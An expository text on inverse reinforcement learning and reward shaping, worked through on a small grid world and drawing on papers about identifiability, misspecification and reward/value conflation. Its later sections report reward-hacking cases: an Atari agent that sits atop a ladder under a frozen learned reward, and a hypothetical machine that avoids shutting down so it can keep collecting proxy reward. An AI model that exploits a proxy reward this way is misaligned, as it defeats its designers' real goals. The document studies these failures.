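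The proof needs care when a task ends. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) states the result for agents that continue forever or that end in an absorbing state, which is a state they never leave. If the goal is absorbing, the agent continues to earn (γ − 1)Φ(goal) on every step after it arrives, and these amounts cancel the remaining term of the sum. If a program stops counting rewards on arrival, the term γ^T Φ(goal) remains, and it depends on T, the number of steps taken to reach the goal. With a penalty of 1 per step, a reward of 20 at the goal and γ = 0.9, the agent would then do best never to arrive if the goal's potential were below about −33. Giving the goal a potential of zero avoids the problem.

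Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, which *Robusta* (2021) restates in full. If an extra reward is not potential-based, there are some dynamics and some reward function for which every policy that is optimal with it is suboptimal without it. Such a reward can still be harmless in other settings. On the grid, a plain bonus of 1 for entering D leaves the direct route best, because the detour adds 2 in step penalties. If the penalty were only 0.4 per step, the detour would add 0.8, and the same bonus would make it worthwhile.

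### A test with closed loops

Without discounting, a shaping reward that comes from a potential sums to zero along any path that returns to its starting state, because the agent ends at the potential it started from. With a plain doorway bonus, a walker that steps from (3,3) to D and back earns x instead of zero, so no potential can produce the bonus.

If the agent can get from any state to any other, passing the test for every loop is also enough to guarantee that a potential exists. We can define Φ(s) as the total extra reward along any path from a fixed reference state to s. All such paths earn the same extra reward, because adding the same return path to any two of them makes two loops that each sum to zero.

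This proviso fails when the walk ends at the goal. For example, a turnstile could add x to the walker's reward for entering D from (1,3) and subtract x for going back the same way, with no other extra reward. Because the walker can't leave the goal, every loop it can walk retraces its own steps, so the extra rewards sum to zero. But the long route earns the extra x and the direct route doesn't, so the walker takes the detour if x is above 2. To catch this case, the test must include the loop all the way round the block, as if the walker could leave the goal. The turnstile can also explain why the walker visits D once and then moves on, which a repeatable bonus on the cell cannot. But a learner that assigns rewards to cells rather than to moves can't represent the turnstile.

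Ng and colleagues trace some well-known "bugs" in shaping to rewards that do not come from a potential. In one example, a simulated cyclist was rewarded for making progress towards its goal and learned to ride in a loop, collecting the reward forever. If the reward had come from a potential, the cyclist would have lost as much by riding away from the goal as it gained by riding back.

With discounting, the extra reward around a loop need not be zero. For a loop of k steps from state s, the discounted sum is −(1 − γ^k)Φ(s). If γ = 0.9 and every state has a potential of −10, the agent receives an extra 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1 at each step, so the total around every loop is positive. The agent still gains nothing by going round, because it would receive the same 1 per step whatever it did. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* warns against the common claim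 that shaping adds no reward around a cycle, because shaping fixes the total extra reward for each policy, not the amount around each loop.

Even with discounting, a plain doorway bonus is not shaping. The bonus gives no extra reward for moving between (3,3) and (3,2) in either direction, so if it were shaping, both cells would have a potential of zero. It also gives nothing for leaving D towards (3,3), so the potential of D would be zero too. Entering D would then earn no extra reward, but the bonus does reward that move.

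The one-off version of the bonus comes closer to shaping. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends the proof to potentials that depend on all the states an agent has visited, so a designer can reward the agent for reaching subgoals in order. On the grid, suppose the potential is 0 until the walker visits D, x from then until it reaches the goal, and 0 at the goal. Without discounting, the walker gains x on its first visit to D, gains nothing on later visits, and loses that x when it reaches the goal. The one-off bonus that the flat learner inferred is the same reward without the loss at the goal.

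Researchers have tried to make it possible to add arbitrary extra rewards without changing the optimal policy. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way in 2015 to convert any reward into a potential-based one, using potentials that depend on the action and the time as well as the state. Behboudian and colleagues showed in 2022 that this conversion can change the optimal policy. The telescoping proof suggests that potentials that depend on actions are risky because different actions in the same state may lose different amounts, which can change their order. Behboudian and colleagues instead reduce the extra reward during training, so that it no longer affects the policy at the end.

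### When every route passes the doorway

A plain bonus can also be harmless on a particular map. Suppose that someone blocks the near door on the grid. The only simple path from the start to the goal now leads through D. On a larger map there could be many paths, but if each of them enters D exactly once, a one-off bonus adds x to all of them and cancels in the maximum-entropy formula:

exp(r(τ) + x) / Σ_τ′ exp(r(τ′) + x) = exp(r(τ)) / Σ_τ′ exp(r(τ′))

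Here r(τ) is the reward along path τ without the bonus. Every value of x fits the walks equally well. The gradient is zero whatever the bonus, as it was for the parking position that every manoeuvre passes through, so the learner does not change x. However many walks it observes, a Bayesian learner's posterior over x equals its prior. A learner biased towards small rewards returns x = 0, which is correct for the demonstrator with the familiar doorway, but it would also return x = 0 for someone who loved the doorway.

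This is non-identifiability, meaning that the behaviour does not contain the information the learner needs. The non-identifiability is less complete if the walker can collect the bonus repeatedly. With γ = 0.9 and the reward of 20 at the goal, a perfectly rational walker leaves D for the goal only if x is at most 5.13, and passes through D at all only if x is at least −21.87. Seeing the walker go straight to the goal rules out values of x outside this range but does not distinguish between those inside it.

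A noisy walker reveals more, because how often it makes mistakes depends on the bonus x. At (3,3), going on to the goal is worth 17.00 and turning back to D is worth 11.87 + x. With β = 1, a walker with no bonus turns back on about 0.6% of visits, while a walker with a bonus of 4.20 turns back on 28%. An observer who knew these frequencies could calculate the bonus.

Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, in general, a Boltzmann-rational policy determines the reward function up to potential-based shaping and S′-redistribution, which changes the rewards for an action's possible outcomes without changing their average. For instance, if pushing a door opens it half the time, adding a reward of 1 for success and −1 for failure does not change the value of pushing. On the grid, every move has only one outcome, so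 shaping is the only ambiguity that matters.

The result requires the walker's mistakes to follow the Boltzmann formula, but a walker that follows a practised routine may make almost no mistakes. If it always goes straight from the start to the goal on the blocked map, a flat learner with β = 1 fits its behaviour best with a penalty of about 0.7 on D, because the penalty makes turning back towards D less likely. The penalty is false but harmless, since the walker has to pass through D anyway.

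The detour differs from both harmless cases. The table compares how strongly ten walks support a one-off bonus of 4.20 over no bonus, for the maximum-entropy learner without discounting. When the near door is open, the demonstrator takes the long route on nine of the ten walks.

| Situation | Odds of the bonus against no bonus | Best route with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Near door blocked | 1 to 1 | Unchanged on this map |
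| Near door open, walker repays the bonus on leaving D | 1 to 1 | Unchanged on any map |
| Near door open, no repayment | About 9 million to 1 | Long route instead of direct route |

When the near door is blocked, the data contain no information about the bonus, and the learner needs other evidence, such as walks on another map. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) cites work by Amin and colleagues and by Cao and colleagues in which combining behaviour from several tasks reduced the ambiguity. When the walker gives back the bonus, both reward functions make the same behaviour best, so there is nothing to resolve. When the door is open and the walker gives nothing back, the learner is confident and wrong, and more walks of the same kind would not help.

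### When a wrong model of planning does no harm

A wrong model of the demonstrator does not always lead to a harmful reward. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) set out to find exactly how a demonstrator can differ from the learner's model before the inferences go wrong. They define a behavioural model, such as Boltzmann rationality with a given β, discount factor and dynamics, as a function that turns a reward function into a policy.

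Let g be the demonstrator's real behavioural model and f the one that the learner assumes. If the true reward function is R*, the learner observes the policy g(R*). With unlimited data, it settles on a reward function R_H that would produce the same policy under its own model:

f(R_H) = g(R*)

Skalse and Abate call f robust to misspecification with g if R_H is always equivalent to R*. Their weaker standard of equivalence requires the two reward functions to have the same optimal policies, and their stronger one requires them to rank all policies in the same order. The definition also requires that the learner would infer an equivalent reward if its model were correct, and that its model allows every policy the demonstrator might follow.

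They then prove that f is robust to a different model g exactly when

g(R) = f(t(R)) for every reward function R

where t is some change to the reward function that preserves the chosen equivalence. In other words, the demonstrator has to behave as the learner's model would if its reward had first gone through a harmless change. Suppose that the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational with β = 0.5 and the learner assumes β = 1. A walker with β = 0.5 behaves exactly like a walker with β = 1 whose rewards are half as large. The learner therefore infers rewards that are half their true size, which leaves every comparison between policies intact.

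To infer a reward function that ranks all policies correctly, a Boltzmann learner can be wrong only about β. Skalse and Abate show that two reward functions rank all policies the same way if and only if they differ only by shaping, S′-redistribution and multiplication by a positive constant. Shaping and redistribution don't affect a Boltzmann-rational policy, and multiplying the rewards has the same effect as changing β.

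The condition is much weaker if the learner only needs the right optimal policies. A Boltzmann learner is then robust if and only if, in every state, the demonstrator's most likely actions are exactly the optimal ones. The demonstrator must also take every action with some probability, although Skalse and Abate expect most sensible algorithms to work without this requirement. The probabilities are otherwise unrestricted. This works because any policy that gives each action some probability is Boltzmann-rational for some reward function, so the learner can match the observed frequencies exactly. It does so with action values that rank the actions by how often the demonstrator takes them, and therefore treats the most frequent actions as optimal.

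The demonstrator that takes the long route on 90% of its walks fails this condition in the first cell. The optimal step there is up, but the demonstrator steps down nine times in ten. A Boltzmann learner that matches this frequency must assign the highest value to stepping down. The same is true for any share of long routes above 50%.

A walker that takes the long route less than half the time can meet the condition. For example, the careless walker from the hand-worked grid takes the longer route on 31% of its walks, and a flat learner inferred a false one-off bonus of 1.73 from them. Every detour reduces the total reward by at least 2 before the bonus is added, so a machine that acted on this bonus would still take the shortest route.

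The false bonus does change the ranking of policies that are worse than the best one. Compare a walker that always takes the long route, in 5 steps, with one that heads for the direct route but sometimes turns back, taking 4.5 steps on average. Under the true reward, the second walker scores higher, at −4.5 against −5. With the bonus, the long route is worth −3.27 and ranks above it. This matters if the machine can't find or carry out the best policy.

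The condition is also strict about ties. From (1,3), both ways to the goal take four steps, so both first steps are optimal. A demonstrator that goes through D nine times in ten makes no mistake, but its most likely action is only one of the two optimal ones. The learner wrongly infers that going through D is strictly better, though a machine that follows the inferred reward still takes an optimal route on this map.

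This kind of equivalence cannot distinguish small errors from large ones, a limitation that Skalse and Abate acknowledge. The maximum-entropy learner infers a bonus of 1.96 if the demonstrator takes the long route on 49% of walks, and 2.04 if it does so on 51%. The inferred rewards are almost the same, but the direct route is best only with the smaller bonus.

Other models of the demonstrator are less robust to misspecification, and a learner that assumes perfect rationality is not robust to any. Reward functions with the same optimal policies predict the same set of optimal actions, so if a change to the reward leaves the optimal policies the same, the demonstrator has no different behaviour to show.

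Maximum causal entropy, a version of maximum-entropy IRL that handles random dynamics, assumes an agent that values unpredictability as well as reward. Such an agent may favour a suboptimal action because more of what could follow it is good. Skalse and Abate give the example of a traveller who takes a direct train rather than a slightly faster route with several connections, where missing one would cause a delay. For the full ranking of policies, this model is robust only to a wrong weight on unpredictability. For optimal policies there is no equally simple condition, but the general rule still applies. A learner that infers a reward of 4.20 for D from the 90% habit has changed which route is best, so it isn't robust to this demonstrator.

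Skalse and Abate find that restricting the set of possible reward functions leaves their positive results largely unchanged, although it can remove some of the counterexamples behind their negative results. A restriction helps avoid the problem only if it excludes the false explanation and keeps the true one. Preferring reward functions with few rewarded cells does not exclude the doorway explanation, because a reward function that rewards the goal and a single doorway is nearly as sparse as one that rewards the goal alone.

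### Behaviour that depends on the current option

All these theorems assume that the demonstrator follows a stationary policy. The demonstrator that walks from (1,3) to (1,1) via D does not, because it moves right from (1,3) at first and up from (1,3) later. No function from reward functions to stationary policies can describe this behaviour, so g is not a behavioural model in Skalse and Abate's sense.

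However, the order of actions does not affect the result of a flat learner that multiplies the probabilities of individual actions. With enough data, its result depends only on how often the demonstrator takes each action in each state. These frequencies form a stationary policy, so the condition about the most likely action can be applied to that policy, even though the theorem does not describe the demonstrator itself.

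Suppose that the demonstrator starts with "go to D" on 90% of its walks from (1,3) to (1,1) and otherwise goes straight up. In 100 walks, it steps right from (1,3) 90 times but up 100 times, because every walk eventually leaves (1,3) upwards. The most frequent action is therefore optimal, both there and in the other cells on the way. To match these frequencies, a Boltzmann learner with β = 1 and no discounting infers a bonus of about 1.89 on D, which is just too small to justify the detour.

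Here the return trip keeps the learner from being misled, because a demonstrator that doubles back through a cell must leave it in the right direction at least as often as in the wrong one. If the detour goes round the block instead, the demonstrator never returns to the cells it first left in the wrong direction, so the learner never sees the right move from them.

### How small errors can become large

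The optimal-policy condition separates demonstrators that mislead the learner from those that do not. In their paper on the sensitivity of IRL, Skalse and Abate also measure how far the inferred reward function is from the true one. They first remove differences due to shaping or redistribution, then scale both reward functions to the same size and take half the distance between them. This measure runs from 0, for reward functions that rank all policies the same way, to 1, for those that rank them in the opposite order.

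An ordinary distance between two lists of rewards would be a misleading measure of how differently they make an agent behave. A potential of 100 on D changes the rewards for entering and leaving it by about 100 without affecting behaviour. Rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 per step are almost identical, but the first favours long walks and the second favours short ones.

Skalse and Abate prove that, for any continuous behavioural model, a demonstrator who deviates from the model by an arbitrarily small amount can lead the learner to a reward function whose distance from the true one, by their measure, is arbitrarily close to 1. A model is continuous if small changes to the reward cause only small changes to the policy, as is the case for Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy.

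In the grid, for example, a walker with β = 1 and no discounting takes the direct route on 50.05% of its walks if it loses 0.001 per step, and on 49.95% if it gains 0.001 per step. The two walkers have opposite preferences, but a deviation of 0.1 percentage points is enough to make one look like the other.

This example depends on rewards so small that the walker barely cares which way it goes. In their longer 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate concede that the proof shows a problem only for reward functions very close to zero, which they consider unlikely in practice. Requiring larger rewards doesn't fully solve the problem, because a large reward function can still consist almost entirely of shaping. But the demonstrator with the familiar doorway is far from indifferent. It misleads the learner by departing from the model in a large and regular way, so a theorem about tiny deviations does little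 to explain its case.

Skalse and Abate's result about the discount factor is more relevant to doorways. They show that if a learner assumes even a slightly wrong γ, its error can't be guaranteed to stay below 0.5, which they regard as very large. They prove the same for errors in the dynamics. The discount factor matters because a shaping reward that leaves the best behaviour unchanged under one value of γ can change it under another.

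Suppose that D has a potential of −100 and γ is 0.9. Entering D then gives a reward of −90, and leaving it on the next step gives 100. These cancel for a walker with this discount factor, so its behaviour can't show whether they are part of its reward. A machine that plans with γ = 0.95 values the later 100 at 95 when it enters D, so each visit is worth an extra 5. The shaping now acts as a doorway bonus, and with the usual step costs and a reward of 20 at the goal, the long route is worth 17.3 and the direct route 16.1. If the machine used γ = 0.901 instead, a potential of −5,000 would add the same 5 to each visit. However small the error in the discount factor is, a large enough potential can produce this bonus.

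Potentials of this size look contrived, and a learner that prefers small rewards would avoid them. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the set of reward functions might weaken their result, as long as the set still includes the true one. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee but doesn't establish how large the error usually is. A preference for small rewards helps less against the bonus of 4.20 on D, which is modest and arises even when the learner knows the discount factor exactly.

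## Learned rewards that make an agent stay at a subgoal

On the 3×3 grid, any repeatable bonus large enough to justify the detour also keeps the walker at the doorway. A far smaller reward can keep an agent at a subgoal if the agent can collect it at every step and takes a long time to get back to its real goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) uses a three-state example to show how small the reward can be.

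### Three states

The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. To reach its terminal goal, where the reward is M, it has to pass through a subgoal, where the reward is −1. Marklund and colleagues call this subgoal the instrumental goal. In the common state and at the subgoal, the agent can move or stay. Moving out of the common state works only with probability ε, so it takes 1/ε steps on average. Moving on from the subgoal always works. After the terminal goal, the agent returns to the common state whatever it does.

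The task never ends, so Marklund and colleagues judge a policy by its average reward per step. An agent that always moves needs 1/ε + 2 steps for a full round and earns M − 1, which gives an average of

(M − 1) / (1/ε + 2) = ε(M − 1) / (1 + 2ε)

For M = 20 and ε = 1/15, a round takes 17 steps and earns 19, or 1.12 per step. An agent that never leaves the common state earns 0, and one that goes to the subgoal and stays there earns −1 per step, the worst possible average.

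Suppose the agent acts on a learned reward, or proxy, that is correct except at the subgoal, where it is M/20 instead of −1. Marklund and colleagues use this proxy to illustrate the problem, and note that staying at the subgoal becomes the best policy under it when ε is small and M is large. Their diagrams use M = 20 and ε = 1/15, but that ε is too large for this proxy to make the agent stay. A round earns 21 in 17 steps under the proxy, or 1.24 per step, while staying earns 1 per step. The table gives the averages for M = 20 and other values of ε.

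| ε | Steps per round | True reward per step, moving on | Proxy reward per step, moving on | Proxy reward per step, staying | Best policy under the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/5 | 7 | 2.71 | 3.00 | 1 | Move on |
| 1/15 | 17 | 1.12 | 1.24 | 1 | Move on |
| 1/19 | 21 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1 | Tie |
| 1/30 | 32 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 1 | Stay |
| 1/100 | 102 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 1 | Stay |

If the proxy reward at the subgoal is a fraction f of M, staying is best when f > ε/(1 + ε), regardless of the size of M. When the common state takes 15 steps, the subgoal needs more than a sixteenth of the goal's reward to make staying best, and when it takes 100 steps, slightly less than a hundredth is enough. The goal still gives much more reward than the subgoal in any single step, but the agent stays because it can collect the subgoal's reward at every step and the goal's only once per round.

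### Slightly confusing reward with value

Marklund and colleagues' theorem concerns one kind of error in the proxy, confusing a state's reward with its value. They measure value relative to the average. With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, starting at the subgoal rather than in the common state saves 15 steps on average. Each step is worth 1.12 to an agent that acts well, so the subgoal's value is 16.8 higher than the common state's, even though its reward is 1 lower. The terminal goal's value is 18.9 higher than the common state's.

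A proxy r̂ conflates the reward r with the value V* to degree β if, apart from a change of scale and an added constant,

r̂ = (1 − β) r + β V*

Here β lies between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to the noise parameter of a Boltzmann-rational agent. The theorem is that if the degree of conflation always stays above some fixed positive amount, then for large enough M and small enough ε, every policy that is optimal under the proxy makes the agent go to the subgoal and stay there, earning −1 per step.

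Both M and ε matter here. Combining the definition with the condition for staying gives the degree of conflation above which the agent stays:

| | ε = 1/15 | ε = 1/1000 |
|---|---|---|
| M = 20 | 12.6% | 5.1% |
| M = 1,000 | 7.2% | 0.2% |

When ε = 1/15, the proxy of M/20 in the first example is a conflation of about 11%, just below the 12.6% at which the agent would stay at the subgoal. If M is fixed at 20, a conflation below 5% is harmless however long the agent has to wait in the common state, because the proxy at the subgoal is still negative. If ε is fixed at 1/15, a conflation below 7% is harmless however large M is. The level of conflation that is harmless shrinks towards zero only when the goal is both very valuable and very hard to reach again.

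The bounds in the proof are conservative. For a conflation of 1%, the proof requires ε below 1/300 and M above 90,000, but with ε = 1/300, an M of about 152 would be enough to make the agent stay.

Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem covers only this one environment and leave a more general version to future work. They also expect their definition of conflation to be too strict for real settings, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. On a larger map, for example, value rises gradually along the whole route to the goal, so a mixture would raise the reward of every cell on the way. A flat learner that puts a single bonus on a doorway makes a different error, so the theorem does not apply to it. The comparison behind the theorem still applies, because an agent will stay near any rewarded place if it earns more per step there than by finishing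 the task and starting again.

"Worst possible" here means only the lowest average reward that this environment allows, a loss of 1 per step. In other environments, how bad it is to stay at the subgoal depends on how much reward the agent loses there.

### Where the confusion could come from

Marklund and colleagues begin with an example in which Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, either because she prefers the taste or because she wants to be healthy. An assistant should cook vegetables more often if she likes the taste, but it could look for a healthier ice cream if she cares about health.

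A common way to learn rewards is to show people pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and ask which they prefer. The learner usually assumes that people compare only the rewards collected during each clip. But a person may prefer a clip that ends at the subgoal to one that ends in the common state because the subgoal is likely to lead to more reward later. The learner can represent that expected later reward only as a reward at the subgoal.

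Marklund and colleagues model such a person as summing the rewards in the clip and adding the value of its last state. They prove that if each comparison is between two single moves from the same state, and the comparisons together link all the states, a learner with unlimited data completely conflates reward with value, so the reward it infers is the value function plus a constant. In the three-state example with M = 20 and ε = 1/15, the learned reward is 16.8 per step for staying at the subgoal and 2.1 for moving on. The agent then stays for any M above 1.08, and the goal is worth pursuing only if M exceeds 1. With longer clips, the learner infers a blend of reward and value.

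Standard IRL does not make this mistake, because its model of the agent compares action values, which include future rewards. A flat learner goes wrong for another reason, when the demonstrator uses options that the learner's model leaves out. Standard IRL would also learn from seeing the demonstrator leave the subgoal. If a perfectly rational agent always moves on when M = 20 and ε = 1/15, the subgoal's reward can't be above 1.25. But the demonstrations would not rule out a reward of 1, and a machine with that reward would stay at the subgoal if its own common state took 30 steps to leave instead of 15.

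One way to reward progress without this danger is to use the optimal advantage as the reward. Marklund and colleagues cite Knox and colleagues (2024) on this quantity, which is the value of an action minus the value of the best action in the same state. It is zero for the best action and negative for all others. In the example, moving on from the subgoal has an advantage of 0 and staying has −2.1, so an agent rewarded with the advantage moves on. This works for the same reason as potential-based shaping, since an agent that stays where it is makes no progress. However, Knox and colleagues found that agents did poorly in a set of episodic tasks when the learned reward only approximated the advantage.

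Van Roy's lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025) recommend changing the model of the person instead. The learner assumes that people judge a clip by its rewards plus the value of the state where it ends, and infers the reward and the value as separate functions. Cundy and Filan's hierarchical learner follows the same principle, with options in place of anticipated rewards. The notes don't include a test of the method, and there appears to be no independent reply to the theorem yet.

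### Which tasks have this structure

Marklund and colleagues expect similar failures in environments with two properties:

- States with a high reward exist, but the agent can't visit them often.
- Other states have a high value and are easy to visit often, but their reward is well below average.

An agent that stays at the subgoal loses a lot because, by the second property, the reward there is low. If that reward were almost as high as the average, the agent would lose little by staying.

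The grid from the worked example has both properties, because the walk ends at the goal and the walker can re-enter D every two steps. Suppose more generally that the task ends at a goal worth M, and that the agent can instead stay at a subgoal worth b per step. Staying forever is worth b/(1 − γ), while moving on after the current step is worth b + γM, so staying is better if b > (1 − γ)M. This threshold is lower for an agent that gives more weight to future rewards. The subgoal has to be worth more than a tenth of the goal when γ = 0.9, but only more than a hundredth when γ = 0.99.

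Marklund and colleagues also describe two hypothetical cases. In the first, a program that treats people with obsessive-compulsive disorder learns its reward from transcripts of professional therapists, who often begin by asking a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute and then extend the time. If the learned reward favours these short successes, the program can keep collecting it while the patient remains in treatment, but a cured patient brings no further reward. The program might therefore never move on to longer exercises. They concede that a provider would notice and correct this, but add that the program might then settle on another subgoal. In the second case, people want a machine to shut down and give it a proxy reward for steps towards doing so. The machine could then earn more reward by staying on and continuing to take those steps.

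Many tasks lack one of the two properties. A taxi driver who always has another passenger waiting can return to the real goal quickly. In the three-state model this corresponds to ε = 1, where a round takes three steps and the subgoal's reward would have to be more than half of the goal's to make the agent stay. In the truck game from the brain-imaging experiments, a player can pick up the package only once per delivery, so a reward for the act of picking it up gives no reason to delay. A reward for having the package on board could cause delay, because the player could keep collecting it by driving around without ever going to the house. Whether a learned reward is dangerous can therefore depend on whether the learner attaches it to an event or to a lasting condition.

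Designers have made the same mistake when writing rewards by hand. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist that rode in circles to collect its reward for progress.

### The ladder in Montezuma's Revenge

As an example with a learned reward, Marklund and colleagues use agents from *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018). Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained these agents to play nine Atari games without access to the score. The agents first imitated recordings of an expert player. Ibarz and colleagues also trained a neural network, the reward model, to predict a reward from the image on the screen. In each run, they fitted it to up to 6,800 comparisons between pairs of clips, each about 1.7 seconds long. In most runs a program made the comparisons by checking which clip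 earned more points, and in the others people made them.

Normally the reward model kept learning from new comparisons while the agent trained. Ibarz and colleagues also took the reward model from the best run of each game, froze it and trained a new agent on it from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agent did much worse than agents trained with a reward model that kept learning. Its predicted reward rose sharply while its actual score collapsed.

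In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores rooms and collects keys and treasure. The player earns the first points by climbing ladders and a rope and jumping over a skull to reach a key. Ibarz and colleagues link to videos of the failures, though their paper doesn't mention a ladder. Marklund and colleagues report that in one video the agent climbs to the top of a ladder and stays there instead of fetching the key. The video also plots the learned reward, which is high while the agent climbs. Marklund and colleagues interpret this as conflation, because the top of the ladder is valuable only as a step towards the key.

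The agent's behaviour matches the three-state example well, but the explanation is less certain. Marklund and colleagues suppose that people's expectations about future rewards enter the learned reward. But the comparisons behind the frozen model probably came from the program, because Ibarz and colleagues chose the best of several runs and had only one run per game with human comparisons. The program compares clips only by the points scored in each, so its comparisons don't reflect expectations about future rewards. According to Van Roy's notes, people made the comparisons and the ladder example comes from a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues, but that paper didn't include Montezuma's Revenge, which was one of three games that Ibarz and colleagues added.

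Ibarz and colleagues suggest that another cause is inaccurate timing in the learned reward. Their reward model predicted the total reward over long stretches of play better than its exact timing, and an agent can exploit a reward that arrives at slightly the wrong moment. A comparison only indicates that one clip was better overall, so if a good clip contains the end of a climb and then the key, the model may give some of the credit to the climb. The agent can then collect that part of the reward without getting the key. Some runs also used automatic comparisons that ranked any clip of the expert above clips of the agent from when it had only learned to imitate the expert. These comparisons could favour whatever places the expert passes through, which would make the error more like that of a flat learner.

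Ibarz and colleagues hid the ends of games and the loss of lives from the agents, so each agent played what appeared to be one continuous game. This doesn't match Marklund and colleagues' further claim that the agent can't revisit its goal because the game ends when the level is complete.

Whichever explanation is right, the ladder illustrates what can happen once a subgoal has its own reward. It is not evidence that flat IRL produces such rewards, because Ibarz and colleagues learned the reward from comparisons and demonstrations, not by fitting a flat model of planning to a player who used options.

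The runs with human comparisons contain a clearer example of people rewarding a means. In Pong and Breakout, the people judging clips prioritized hitting the ball over scoring points. Under the learned reward, the agent could sometimes earn more by letting the ball drop, because the restart offered another easy hit. The judges also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. They may have hoped to encourage this, but the learned reward trapped the agent in repetitive behaviour that made no progress.

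Ibarz and colleagues found persistent failures of the ladder kind only when they froze the reward model. While comparisons continued, the clips being compared soon included some of the agent exploiting the reward, and the model learned to rate these lower. Agents trained this way still sometimes got worse for a while as their predicted reward rose, especially when the comparisons contained errors. Ordinary IRL has no such correction, because its demonstrations come from someone who left the doorway and went on to the goal, so they include no examples of an agent that stays there.

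## The doorway reward in a changed map

The main reason to infer a reward instead of copying behaviour is to act well where the old behaviour no longer fits. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace this idea to the economist Robert Lucas, who argued that people's decision rules change with their circumstances. Predicting what they will do in new circumstances therefore requires knowing the rewards behind those rules. A false doorway bonus is a problem when the inferred reward is used in new circumstances.

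The bonus of 4.20 on D came from a demonstrator that takes the long route on 90% of its walks. On the original 3×3 grid, a machine that maximises the learned reward takes this route every time and needs 5 steps instead of 3. On other maps, the same bonus can add more than two extra steps, or none.

### Moving the goal and the walls

Suppose the machine has the new map and the goal's new position, plans perfectly and does not discount future rewards. Each step still gives a reward of −1. The table shows how much true reward the machine loses compared with the best route, for three versions of the bonus.

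| Change to the map | Bonus paid once | Bonus paid on every entry | Bonus repaid on leaving D |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | Grows without limit | 0 |
| Goal moved to (1,1) | 4 | Grows without limit | 0 |
| D walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Near door blocked | 0 | Grows without limit | 0 |

The goal, at (1,1), is one step above the start. With a one-off bonus, the machine walks down to (1,3), right to D, then back the same way and up to the goal, taking 5 steps instead of 1. Under the learned reward, this walk is worth 4.20 − 5 = −0.80, slightly more than the −1 for going straight to the goal. The margin is so small that the result depends on details of the demonstrations. If the demonstrator had taken the long route on 88% of its walks, the bonus would have been 3.99 and the machine would have gone straight to the goal.

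If D is walled off, the machine can't collect the bonus and takes the direct route. If the near door is blocked, every route passes through D, so a one-off bonus doesn't affect which route the machine takes.

A bonus for every entry into D is far worse. Stepping off D and back gains a net 2.20 under the learned reward and loses 2 under the true reward, so the machine repeats this move forever. After 100 steps it has entered D 50 times, and the learned reward totals about 110 while the true reward totals −100.

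Other rewards fit the original walks equally well but lead to different behaviour on the new maps. A penalty of 4.20 on the near door also makes the machine take the long route on the original grid, but when the goal is at (1,1), the machine goes straight there. If someone opens the blocked centre cell, the machine with this penalty reaches the original goal in 3 steps without using the near door, while the machine with the one-off bonus on D still takes 5.

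### How large the loss can be

The loss from a one-off bonus has a simple upper limit. Let J be the true expected reward of a policy, π* the policy that is best under the true reward, and π̂ the policy that is best with the bonus x added. Let P* and P̂ be the probabilities that these two policies visit D. Because π̂ is best with the bonus,

J(π̂) + xP̂ ≥ J(π*) + xP*

and therefore

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ x(P̂ − P*) ≤ x

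The machine never loses more true reward than the size of the false bonus, so with a bonus of 4.20 it loses at most 4.20 per walk. A detour on the grid always adds an even number of steps, so the actual maximum is 4. Moving the goal to (1,1) reaches that maximum, so no other change to the walls, the start or the goal could be worse. With false bonuses on several doorways, the limit is the sum of the bonuses.

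This limit assumes that the rest of the learned reward is correct. If the new map has a hazard beside D that the learned reward leaves out, the machine may walk into it, and the loss then depends on the hazard.

If the machine receives the bonus on every entry, the expected number of entries replaces the probability of a visit, and that number has no upper limit. Discounting keeps the total bonus finite, but it can still be large. With γ = 0.99 and a goal worth 20, the direct route is worth 17.6, whereas walking back and forth at D forever is worth −100, a loss of 117.6. With γ = 0.9, the same bonus does no harm, because 4.20 is too little to draw the machine away from the direct route. The machine's behavior changes at a γ of about 0.934. A machine that gives more weight to the future is usually better at reaching distant goals, but here it is also more likely to stay at the doorway.

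A shaping term causes no loss on any map as long as the machine uses the same discount factor and computes the term from the states it actually moves between, so the last column of the table contains only zeros.

### A door that opens after the demonstrations

Suppose the near door is blocked while the learner watches, so the walks contain no information about a one-off bonus. If the door opens later, a machine with a bonus below 2 takes the direct route and a machine with a bonus above 2 takes the detour. The route depends entirely on what the learner assumed about the bonus before it saw any walks.

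A preference for small rewards again gives the right answer. A Bayesian learner might begin with a normal distribution for x with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. It assigns a 16% probability to a bonus above 2, both before the first walk and after the ten-thousandth. It takes the direct route if it acts on its average estimate, but it takes the detour about one time in six if it acts on a single reward function drawn from its posterior.

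Watching the demonstrator again once the door is open would settle the matter if the demonstrator had no habit. But ours goes through D nine times in ten even when it has a choice, so the learner, which had no evidence before, now has strong evidence for the wrong answer, a bonus of 4.20.

### Shaping terms attached to actions

Shaping can stop being harmless if the learner stores it in the wrong form. Many IRL methods learn a reward r(s, a) for taking an action in a state, without reference to the state that follows. On a fixed map this makes no difference, because the action determines the next state. The learner can write the shaping term as

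γΦ(T(s, a)) − Φ(s)

where T(s, a) is the state that action a leads to. If the map changes, T changes, but the learned numbers stay the same.

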